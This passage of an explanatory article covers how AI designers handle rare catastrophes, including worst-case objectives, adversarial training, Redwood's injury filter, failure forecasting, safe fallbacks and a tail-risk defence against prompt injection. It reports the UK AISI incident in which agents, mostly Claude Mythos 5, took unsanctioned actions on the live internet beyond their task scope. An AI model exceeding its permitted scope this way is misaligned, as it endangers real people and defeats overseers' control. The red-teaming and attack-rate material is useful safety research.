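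Robust MDPs apply the same kind of caution, and *Robust Q-Learning for finite ambiguity sets* (2024) adapts Q-learning to them. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) recommends acting as if the world were worse than the data suggest, within the limits of what is plausible. The agent looks for the policy with the best guaranteed *expected* return. This reduces overestimates but adds underestimates, so the paper's algorithms include a parameter that adjusts the pessimism.

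A cautious designer who doesn't know the probability of a loss can plan for the highest probability that is still plausible given the data. After 30,000 episodes without a loss, that is about 1 in 10,000 at 95 per cent confidence. The worst-case objective makes the agent act as if the loss were certain, which is much more cautious than ignorance of the probability can justify once there are data.

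Some of the possible outcomes may also be unknown. The worst-case objective requires a complete list of what can happen, though not the probabilities. Rawls admits that people who don't know their place in society couldn't list the possible circumstances, so he claims only that his principles have "a relation to the maximin rule". The worst-case objective doesn't protect against a type of failure the designer has overlooked, because that failure isn't in the model.

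### Repetition and ruin

The other part of the last premise is that repetition multiplies the probability of a low return. Over 10,000 episodes, Rare-loss has a 63 per cent chance of losing 1000 at least once. But repetition also multiplies its gains. Rare-loss would need 20 or more losses to finish with a lower total than Steady, which has a probability of less than one in a billion billion. If losses simply add up, repetition makes Rare-loss the safer choice for anyone who cares about the total.

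The result is very different if the first loss ends the run. García and Fernández give the examples of a firm that goes bankrupt and a learning helicopter that can't recover from a crash. Suppose Rare-loss earns 12 per episode until it loses 1000, and then nothing more.

| Planned episodes | Steady, total | Rare-loss, expected total if the first loss ends the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | about 11,300 |
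| 10,000 | 100,000 | about 75,200 |
| 100,000 | 1,000,000 | about 119,000 |

Steady has the higher expected total for any run longer than about 3,600 episodes. Rare-loss's expected total can't exceed about 119,000, however long the run is, because the loss eventually ends the run. If the loss came once in a billion episodes, Steady would still overtake Rare-loss after about 376 million episodes. Over an endless run without discounting, maximizing the mean therefore rules out any positive probability of ruin, just as the worst-case objective does.

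This is the best argument for ignoring how rare a catastrophe is. It doesn't require the catastrophe to be infinitely bad, because it counts everything the agent loses afterwards. But it does require a very long run and an alternative with no risk of ruin. If Steady had a small chance of ruin, both expected totals would be finite and the probabilities would matter again.

Designers can account for ruin by scoring the whole deployment instead of one episode. They can also restrict the agent to states from which it can return to where it started with a probability they choose. In their survey, García and Fernández attribute this second approach to Moldovan and Abbeel. The approach still allows some risk of ruin, but the designers decide how much.

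### A large but finite penalty

When the designers know the probability of a catastrophe, they can make the mean reject it by assigning a large enough loss. Suppose Rare-loss loses L with probability p and otherwise returns 12. Its mean is below Steady's 10 when

L > 2/p − 12

The required loss is larger if Rare-loss's other returns are higher. If those returns were 1,000, L would have to exceed 990/p − 1,000.

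| Probability of the loss | Loss needed if Rare-loss otherwise returns 12 | Loss needed if it otherwise returns 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 188 | 98,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 20,000 | about 9.9 million |
| 1 in a million | about 2 million | about 990 million |
| 1 in a billion | about 2 billion | about 990 billion |

No finite loss is large enough to make an agent that maximizes mean return reject Rare-loss at every probability. A loss of 3 billion is enough at 1 in a billion but not at 1 in a trillion. Designers who know the highest return available and the smallest probability of loss they want the agent to reject can choose a loss large enough for that probability and every higher one.

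The mean with a large penalty also does better than the worst-case objective when every policy carries some risk. If the loss is 2 billion, a policy with a one-in-a-million chance of it scores about −2,000, and one with a 1 in 100 chance scores about −20 million. An agent that maximises the mean will prefer the safer policy, whereas under the worst-case objective both score −2 billion and tie.

To choose the penalty, designers must state how bad the catastrophe is compared with ordinary gains. People may find it distasteful to put a number on deaths, and a number that is too low will make the agent accept risks that they would reject. Designers who use the worst-case objective don't have to choose a number, because it treats the catastrophe as infinitely bad compared with ordinary gains.

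### When the argument holds

Suppose the designers have tested Rare-loss for N episodes without seeing a loss, so they plan for a loss probability of 3/N, the approximate 95 per cent upper limit. They should then reject it if

L > 2N/3 − 12

For a catastrophe they value at −20 million, this means rejecting Rare-loss unless it completes about 30 million test episodes without a loss. If they can't run that many, Steady scores higher on both the mean under their cautious estimate and the worst-case objective. The worst-case objective has the practical advantage that nobody has to agree on the exact probability or loss.

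So it is reasonable to refuse a rare catastrophe when there is an alternative that is safe because of how it works, not just because it has a clean test record, and when the rewards include the harm that inaction can cause. The extra gain from the riskier policy must also be small compared with the loss multiplied by the highest probability of catastrophe that is plausible given the evidence. This last condition is easier to meet when the catastrophe would end a long deployment, because the loss then includes all the later returns. If every policy carries some risk of the catastrophe, the designers have to compare how large those risks are.

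## Avoiding catastrophes in rare trajectories of AI systems

Designers who want to rule out catastrophes usually also want a high average return from everything else the system does. Maximising the mean return does not rule out catastrophes, and maximising the worst-case return gives up average return even where no catastrophe is possible. These designers need an objective that treats catastrophes separately and a way to find catastrophic trajectories so rare that ordinary training would almost never include them.

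### Learning with catastrophes

In 2016 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want), proposed an objective of this kind called "learning with catastrophes". An agent goes through a series of episodes, each producing a trajectory and a reward between 0 and 1. During training, a judge can examine any trajectory, real or invented, and decide whether it is catastrophic. Once the agent is deployed, there is no time to consult the judge.

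A trajectory is catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible enough that people could expect it to handle them. For a weak system, a person can judge this. A more capable system might do damage that looks harmless to a person, so the judge has to be a team of people and AI systems more competent than the agent.

Christiano scores the agent with two numbers, the probability of a catastrophe and the total reward if none occurs. He assumes that some policies never produce a catastrophic trajectory, and the aim is to do as well as the best of them:

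maximise mean(π) among policies π with P_π(catastrophe) = 0, whatever the environment does

Suppose the judge regards a loss of 1000 as the only catastrophic return in the running example. We can add a policy called Coin-toss, which returns 0 or 22 with equal probability.

| Policy | Probability of catastrophe | Mean | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Rare-loss | 0.0001 | 11.90 | −1000 |
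| Long-shot | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Coin-toss | 0 | 11 | 0 |

An agent that maximises the mean chooses Rare-loss, and one that maximises the worst-case value chooses Steady. An agent with Christiano's objective chooses Coin-toss, because it has the highest mean of the policies that can't cause a catastrophe. Coin-toss returns 0 half the time, but the judge doesn't class that as a catastrophe, so it affects the objective only through the mean.

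A strict floor on returns, as in *Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees*, would give the same choice here. The two rules differ when the return poorly reflects how bad the behaviour was. A delivery car that spends an hour in traffic and one that speeds down a residential street might earn the same return, but the judge would flag only the second. A catastrophe can even have a high return if the designers forgot to penalise it.

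When every policy can cause the catastrophe, all policies tie on worst-case value, so that value can't distinguish between them. Keeping the two numbers separate also avoids this problem, because the probabilities of catastrophe still show which policy is safer.

### Searching for failures before they happen

Christiano describes a procedure that would "harden" any competent learner before each real episode:

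1. Run the agent in every possible environment.
2. If any run is catastrophic, add it to the training data with a reward of −1, let the agent learn from it, and start again.
3. If no run is catastrophic, let the agent begin the real episode.

One version of Rare-loss loses 1000 only on one particular input, which ordinary training would include about once in 10,000 episodes. The search finds this input before the first real episode and keeps returning it to the training data until the agent handles it properly. The penalty can therefore be as small as −1, whereas an agent trained only on ordinary episodes would need a very large penalty to learn from such a rare loss.

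The procedure ends if the learner is competent. The number of catastrophes the procedure adds to the training data is at most the time the learner needs to find the best catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of real episodes.

But nobody can search every environment. If the environment can show the agent any of 10 observations at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible observation sequences, and checking a billion of them per second would take about 3,200 years.

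The practical version is a form of adversarial training that replaces the full search with a second learner, the adversary. The agent and the adversary take turns, with the adversary acting as the environment. If the result is catastrophic, the adversary gets a reward of +1 and the agent learns from the failure with a reward of −1. Otherwise, the adversary gets −1 and they play again. The agent may start a real episode only after the adversary has failed to cause a catastrophe in a chosen number of games in a row.

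### Can any policy be safe whatever happens?

The assumption that some policy never causes a catastrophe, whatever the environment does, is strong. It is false if the environment can do anything and the judge looks only at outcomes, because for any outcome the judge would condemn, some environment produces it regardless of what the agent does. For example, a pedestrian can step in front of even the most careful driver.

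Designers can avoid this by limiting what the environment may do, or by having the judge condemn bad decisions rather than bad outcomes. Christiano's definition does some of both, since it requires a bad decision and plausible observations. This makes the assumption much easier to believe but weakens the guarantee. An agent that satisfies it could still be involved in a disaster it could not have foreseen, or fail in a situation that the judge wrongly dismissed as too implausible.

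### Can anyone know that the search is finished?

In practice, an adversary's failure to find a catastrophe doesn't show that none exists. If the adversary loses 1,000 games in a row, designers can be 95 per cent confident that it wins fewer than about 0.3 per cent of games, provided the games are independent and neither player changes. That bound doesn't apply to a different adversary or to the real world.

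Suppose the first failure takes 2 seconds to find, the second 4, the third 8, and so on. A day-long search would find 15 failures, and a year-long search would find 23. Even a search a thousand times as fast would find only about ten more in the same time. Deployment is a far larger search than any designer can run, so it would probably find failures the designers had missed.

Designers can use formal verification to try to prove that no input leads to a catastrophe, which would remove the need to search for such inputs. But this requires an exact definition of catastrophe, and nobody has one for most of the harms that worry designers. Designers can also inspect the model's internals for signs that it would misbehave in untested conditions. This could make the adversary's job much easier, but it might not reveal every failure. If designers keep training away the failures their tools reveal,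 the remaining failures may be the ones the tools can't detect.

### Low stakes and high stakes

In a low-stakes setting, no single action can be catastrophic, so designers can judge the agent by its average performance, watch for mistakes and correct them with more training. In a high-stakes setting, one action can be catastrophic, so a correction afterwards comes too late. The stakes depend on what the system is allowed to do as well as on the system itself. A language model that drafts payments for an accountant to approve has lower stakes than the same model with direct access to the bank account.

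Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, point out that most experiments on aligning AI systems had aimed at good average performance in settings where no single action is catastrophic. They define a high-stakes task by a measure of average performance and a type of failure that must never occur. As in Christiano's framework, people can recognise this failure during training but can't check every output afterwards. They might examine tens of thousands of outputs, while the system later produces hundreds of millions.

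Very low failure rates are hard to measure, so Ziegler and colleagues propose instead measuring the failure rate on examples that people have written to make the system fail, and how long it takes someone to find a new failure.

### Redwood's injury filter

A language model gives every possible text a positive probability, so it can't completely avoid a class of texts unless something blocks them. Ziegler and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tried to build a filter to do this. Their system received three sentences of a story and had to add a fourth without introducing an injury to any character. A language model trained on fan fiction proposed sentences, and a classifier scored each one for injury. The system discarded those that scored too high. The researchers counted any injurious sentence that got through as a catastrophe.

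They first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled examples, then attacked and retrained it in three rounds. In the first round, contractors wrote stories that described an injury but received a low score, which gave 1,492 training examples. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased such stories, adding 12,514 examples. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score, adding 4,904. To make the comparison fair, they trained every version on the same total number of examples.

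The filter rejected any sentence that scored above about 0.2 per cent, a threshold so cautious that it also rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. This barely affected the quality of the writing. Contractors who compared a filtered sentence with an unfiltered one preferred the filtered one a little over 49 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no loss of quality.

| Classifier | Injurious sentences missed, out of 2,447 | Harmless sentences rejected | Average time to find a failure by hand | Average time with the tool |
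|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 2 | 25.5% | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| After all three rounds | 2 | 24.5% | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary text. The original classifier's threshold was so strict that it missed only 2 of the 2,447 injurious sentences, too few for the test to detect a modest improvement. But adversarial training doubled the time people needed to find failures when they were trying to break the filter. The failures they found also tended to be less severe and to imply an injury rather than describe one.

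The final filter was reliable by ordinary standards. It accepted roughly 74,000 of the about 100,000 sentences in its test set, and two of those it accepted were injurious. That is about 1 in 37,000, or 27 per million. Because only two failures were observed, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 12,000 at 95 per cent confidence. Finding a failure by reading random output would take tens of thousands of sentences, but a contractor with the tool could find one in less than half an hour.

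In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, the paper's first author, writing as dmz (2022), says that Redwood's team originally aimed for a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injurious sentence. They thought this would be the first case of deep learning avoiding a hard-to-define catastrophe with extremely high reliability, but the project fell short of that aim. They also came to think that their first announcement had been too positive for such weak results.

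The classifier was small even for 2022, so the experiment can't show how well the same method would work with current models. It does show that a classifier can rarely fail on ordinary inputs and still have failures that a determined person finds quickly. For a system that adversaries will attack, the time they need to find a failure is a more relevant measure than the failure rate on ordinary inputs.

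### Forecasting failures too rare to test

Designers who can't find every failure may still be able to estimate how bad the remaining ones are. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) give an example in which one prompt in a hundred million makes a chatbot likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably include none of these, but ten billion prompts in real use would include about a hundred.

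They build on a forecasting method that Jones and colleagues proposed in 2025. Testers don't wait for failures, but give every prompt a risk score for how close the model came to failing, based for instance on the probability of a harmful reply. On a suitable scale, the highest scores often follow a simple pattern:

ln P(score > τ) ≈ aτ + b

Here τ is any high score, and a and b are numbers that testers fit to the highest scores in their results. Suppose 1 prompt in 10 scores above 2, 1 in 100 above 3, and 1 in 1,000 above 4. Each tenfold drop in frequency adds one point to the score, so testers would predict that 1 prompt in a million scores above 7.

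The prediction can be far too low if real use includes a dangerous kind of prompt that the test set lacks. If 1 prompt in 100,000 scores 20, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 1 per cent chance of including one, but a million real prompts would include about ten. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The prediction was too low for all eleven language models they tested.

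No forecaster can learn about rare prompts from common ones if the two are unrelated. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model to make them more alike. At each step, they randomly divide a large collection of inputs into a small test set and a large set that stands in for real use. They use the small set to forecast the highest risk scores in the large one, then adjust the model to reduce the squared error of the forecast.

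A model could also make its failures easy to predict by failing more often. In training without protection against this, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore blocks any adjustment aimed at raising an input's risk score, and a further penalty keeps the model's ordinary behaviour close to what it was.

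They tested the method on two tasks. In the first, a small language model had to keep a password secret from users who tried to extract it. About 0.3 per cent of the prompts were of an especially effective kind, so a test set of 44 usually contained none, but a simulated deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. In the second, an agent had to cross a grid to reach a goal, and about 0.15 per cent of the grids contained many traps. The table shows how many times smaller the squared forecast error became on new passwords and new grids.

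| Method | Password game | Grid with traps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the forecast without changing the model | less than 6 | 6 |
| Train the model to reduce risk directly | less than 6 | 15 |
| Reduce risk directly, then correct the forecast | less than 6 | 26 |
| Train for an accurate forecast | about 60 | 14 |
| Train for an accurate forecast, then correct it | about 75 | 52 |

In the password game, training for an accurate forecast and training directly to reduce risk both lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude. The distinct benefit of forecast training was therefore a better estimate of the model's safety rather than a safer model. On the grid, forecast training had no advantage in forecasting until Schwarzer and Niekum also corrected the forecast, but it improved the agent's worst result somewhat more than direct training did.

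The forecast is for a given number of inputs, so it isn't a lower bound on returns. A deployment ten times as large would have a higher predicted maximum. The forecast also covers the worst input, not the worst random outcome, because each input's score already accounts for the probability of failure.

Schwarzer and Niekum trained only models of up to 8 billion parameters, and the two main tasks were artificial. Training on a risk score can also make the score a worse measure of danger. In the password game, the score covered only the first word or part-word of the reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later. To check for this, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from each version of one model. The original version leaked the password in 388 replies and the trained version in none.

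### Training models to give up safely

A model that accurately forecasts a likely failure still needs a better option than attempting the task. If success earns 1 and everything else earns 0, even a 1 per cent chance of success is better than stopping, so training teaches the model to guess. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a fallback, such as admitting defeat or undoing changes, that earns a reward c between 0 and 1, while an error still earns 0. An agent that maximises the mean should then attempt a task only if its chance of success is greater than c.

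Ordinary training often doesn't reach this policy. In a maze where agents could solve the puzzle or take an easy route to a safe square, those trained with GRPO or RLOO went to the safe square every time when c was 0.4. When c was 0.1, use of the safe square fell towards zero with RLOO. This happens because training adjusts the model less and less as one outcome comes to dominate. An agent that nearly always goes to the safe square tries the puzzle too rarely to learn that some attempts would succeed.

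Their alternative, GracefulRL, maximises

(1 − c) ln P(success) + c ln P(no error)

This is the TailRL objective of Ramasubramanian and colleagues, applied to three possible rewards. The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so training keeps pushing the model to attempt tasks it has almost stopped attempting.

The logarithm can also preserve errors that maximising the mean would eliminate. Suppose a model succeeds in 1 per cent of its attempts at a task and can control only how often it tries. With c = 0.8, the mean is highest if it never tries, but the GracefulRL objective is highest if it tries about 20 per cent of the time, even though nearly all of those attempts are errors. In practice the error rate can be lower, because a batch of sampled answers with no successes does not reinforce trying.

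Arora and colleagues used GracefulRL to train a model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with an instruction in each prompt about how cautious to be. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the model's error rate was 79.1 per cent when it was instructed always to answer and 8.9 per cent under the most cautious instruction, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. GracefulRL also achieved more successes with fewer errors than a competing method, in which the model states its confidence and withholds its answer when that confidence is below a threshold.

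They also tested a model on Minesweeper, a puzzle in which uncovering a mine ends the game. A game counted as a fallback if the model avoided the mines but did not finish the puzzle within 12 turns. MaxRL, the main comparison, gives no reward for the fallback.

| Method | c | Success | Error | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxRL | 0 | 67.4% | 17.0% | 15.6% |
| GracefulRL | 0.25 | 66.0% | 13.4% | 20.6% |
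| GracefulRL | 0.5 | 77.4% | 6.0% | 16.6% |
| GracefulRL | 0.75 | 73.6% | 5.6% | 20.8% |
| RLOO | 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

With c = 0.5, the model hit fewer mines and solved more puzzles. Arora and colleagues suspect that learning to play safely led it to positions where the puzzle was easier to finish. The MaxRL model made most of its errors late in the game, when a gamble could still earn a reward but a safe move often couldn't.

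RLOO has the best worst-case result in this test because it never hit a mine, but it never solved a puzzle either. It resembles the agent that stands still at the edge of Gaskett's cliff, though for a different reason, since RLOO was trained to maximise the mean return and got stuck.

An error rate of 6 per cent is far too high when errors could be catastrophic, and the reward treats all errors as equally bad. Designers also have to supply a safe fallback, which Arora and colleagues admit can be difficult and varies between fields. They haven't tested the method on coding agents or other long tasks.

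### A risk budget shared between steps

In a long task, several steps that each look acceptable can add up to an unacceptable risk. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, therefore give an agent one risk budget for the whole task. Their method, TAS, checks each planned action and reduces the budget as the agent takes risks, so a risky early step leaves less room for risk later. It doesn't retrain the model.

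Before the agent acts, TAS samples several possible results and gives each a cost, using fixed rules and a language model. It then takes a weighted average of the highest costs, with more weight on the very highest. This is similar to CVaR, except that CVaR weights the worst outcomes equally. If the average is within the remaining budget, the agent may proceed. Otherwise, TAS makes it choose another action, and after several rejections the task ends with a safe standard reply.

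For example, suppose the remaining budget is 8 and TAS samples 20 results, of which 19 cost 1 and one costs 30. The ordinary average is 2.45, so the action would pass. At the cut-off that Pan and colleagues recommend, TAS would average only the two highest costs, 1 and 30. That average is 15.5, so TAS would reject the action.

The main tests involved prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text an agent reads. The figures below are attackers' average success rates across four language models. For each type of attack, the "best competing defence" is the one with the lowest average.

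| Defence | Instructions in the user's prompt | Instructions in material from tools |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9% | 48.6% |
| Best competing defence | 63.9% | 46.0% |
| TAS | 45.2% | 29.7% |
| TAS with an ordinary average of costs | 78.9% | 46.8% |

TAS reduced successful attacks by 41 per cent for the first type and 39 per cent for the second. (The paper's text gives 47.95 and 70.25 per cent, which its table of results doesn't support.) Without attacks, agents succeeded at ordinary tasks slightly more often with TAS (63.6 per cent) than without any defence (61.8 per cent). On another benchmark, AgentDojo, attacks on an agent based on GPT-4o succeeded 3.9 per cent of the time with TAS and 47.5 per cent without a defence.

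When TAS used the ordinary average cost, it was hardly better than no defence. Pan and colleagues take this as evidence that averages miss rare, high-cost failures. The comparison may be unfair, because the average cost is never higher than the average of the worst costs, so limiting it to the same budget lets more actions through. A smaller budget might have reduced the difference.

Attacks that succeed almost half the time aren't rare failures, so these results provide little evidence about catastrophes. Like other methods that rely on samples, TAS can also miss rare outcomes. If an action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disastrous result, 20 samples will include that result only about 0.2 per cent of the time. When the samples don't include the disaster, the weight TAS gives to the worst sample makes no difference.

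### Unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs

Evidence that a small share of runs can matter comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. In July 2026, it gave agents based on seven models a cybersecurity challenge inside a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) says that in 10 of the 122 runs, the agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so the conditions differed from those for ordinary users.

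| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The count of nine runs for Mythos 5 comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), by the model's developer. About 8 per cent of all runs included unsanctioned actions, but the share was 21 per cent for Mythos 5. This is frequent compared with the one-in-a-million losses that make testing so difficult. Even so, if AISI had run Mythos 5 only five times, it would have had about a 31 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. (This assumes independent runs, and some weren't, because later agents used material that an earlier one had left online.)

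We can't infer from the figures how often such behaviour occurs elsewhere, and AISI warns against doing so. It is also unclear whether the agents understood they were affecting the real world. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without exceeding the intended scope. But agents also exceeded that scope in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge.

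AISI attributes this behavior to the agents trying to complete the task. An agent that optimizes only for success has a reason to take a forbidden route when the permitted ones fail, much as the MaxRL model took a risk at the end of a Minesweeper game. A reward for reporting that the task is impossible might help, though nobody has tested GracefulRL in a setting like this.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. In the most serious case, a person noticed what the agent was attempting and refused to allow it. AISI concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, through human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. It now requires a positive reason for giving an agent internet access, and it is adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen. These measures can help even if training has left some rare failures in place and testers haven't seen them.
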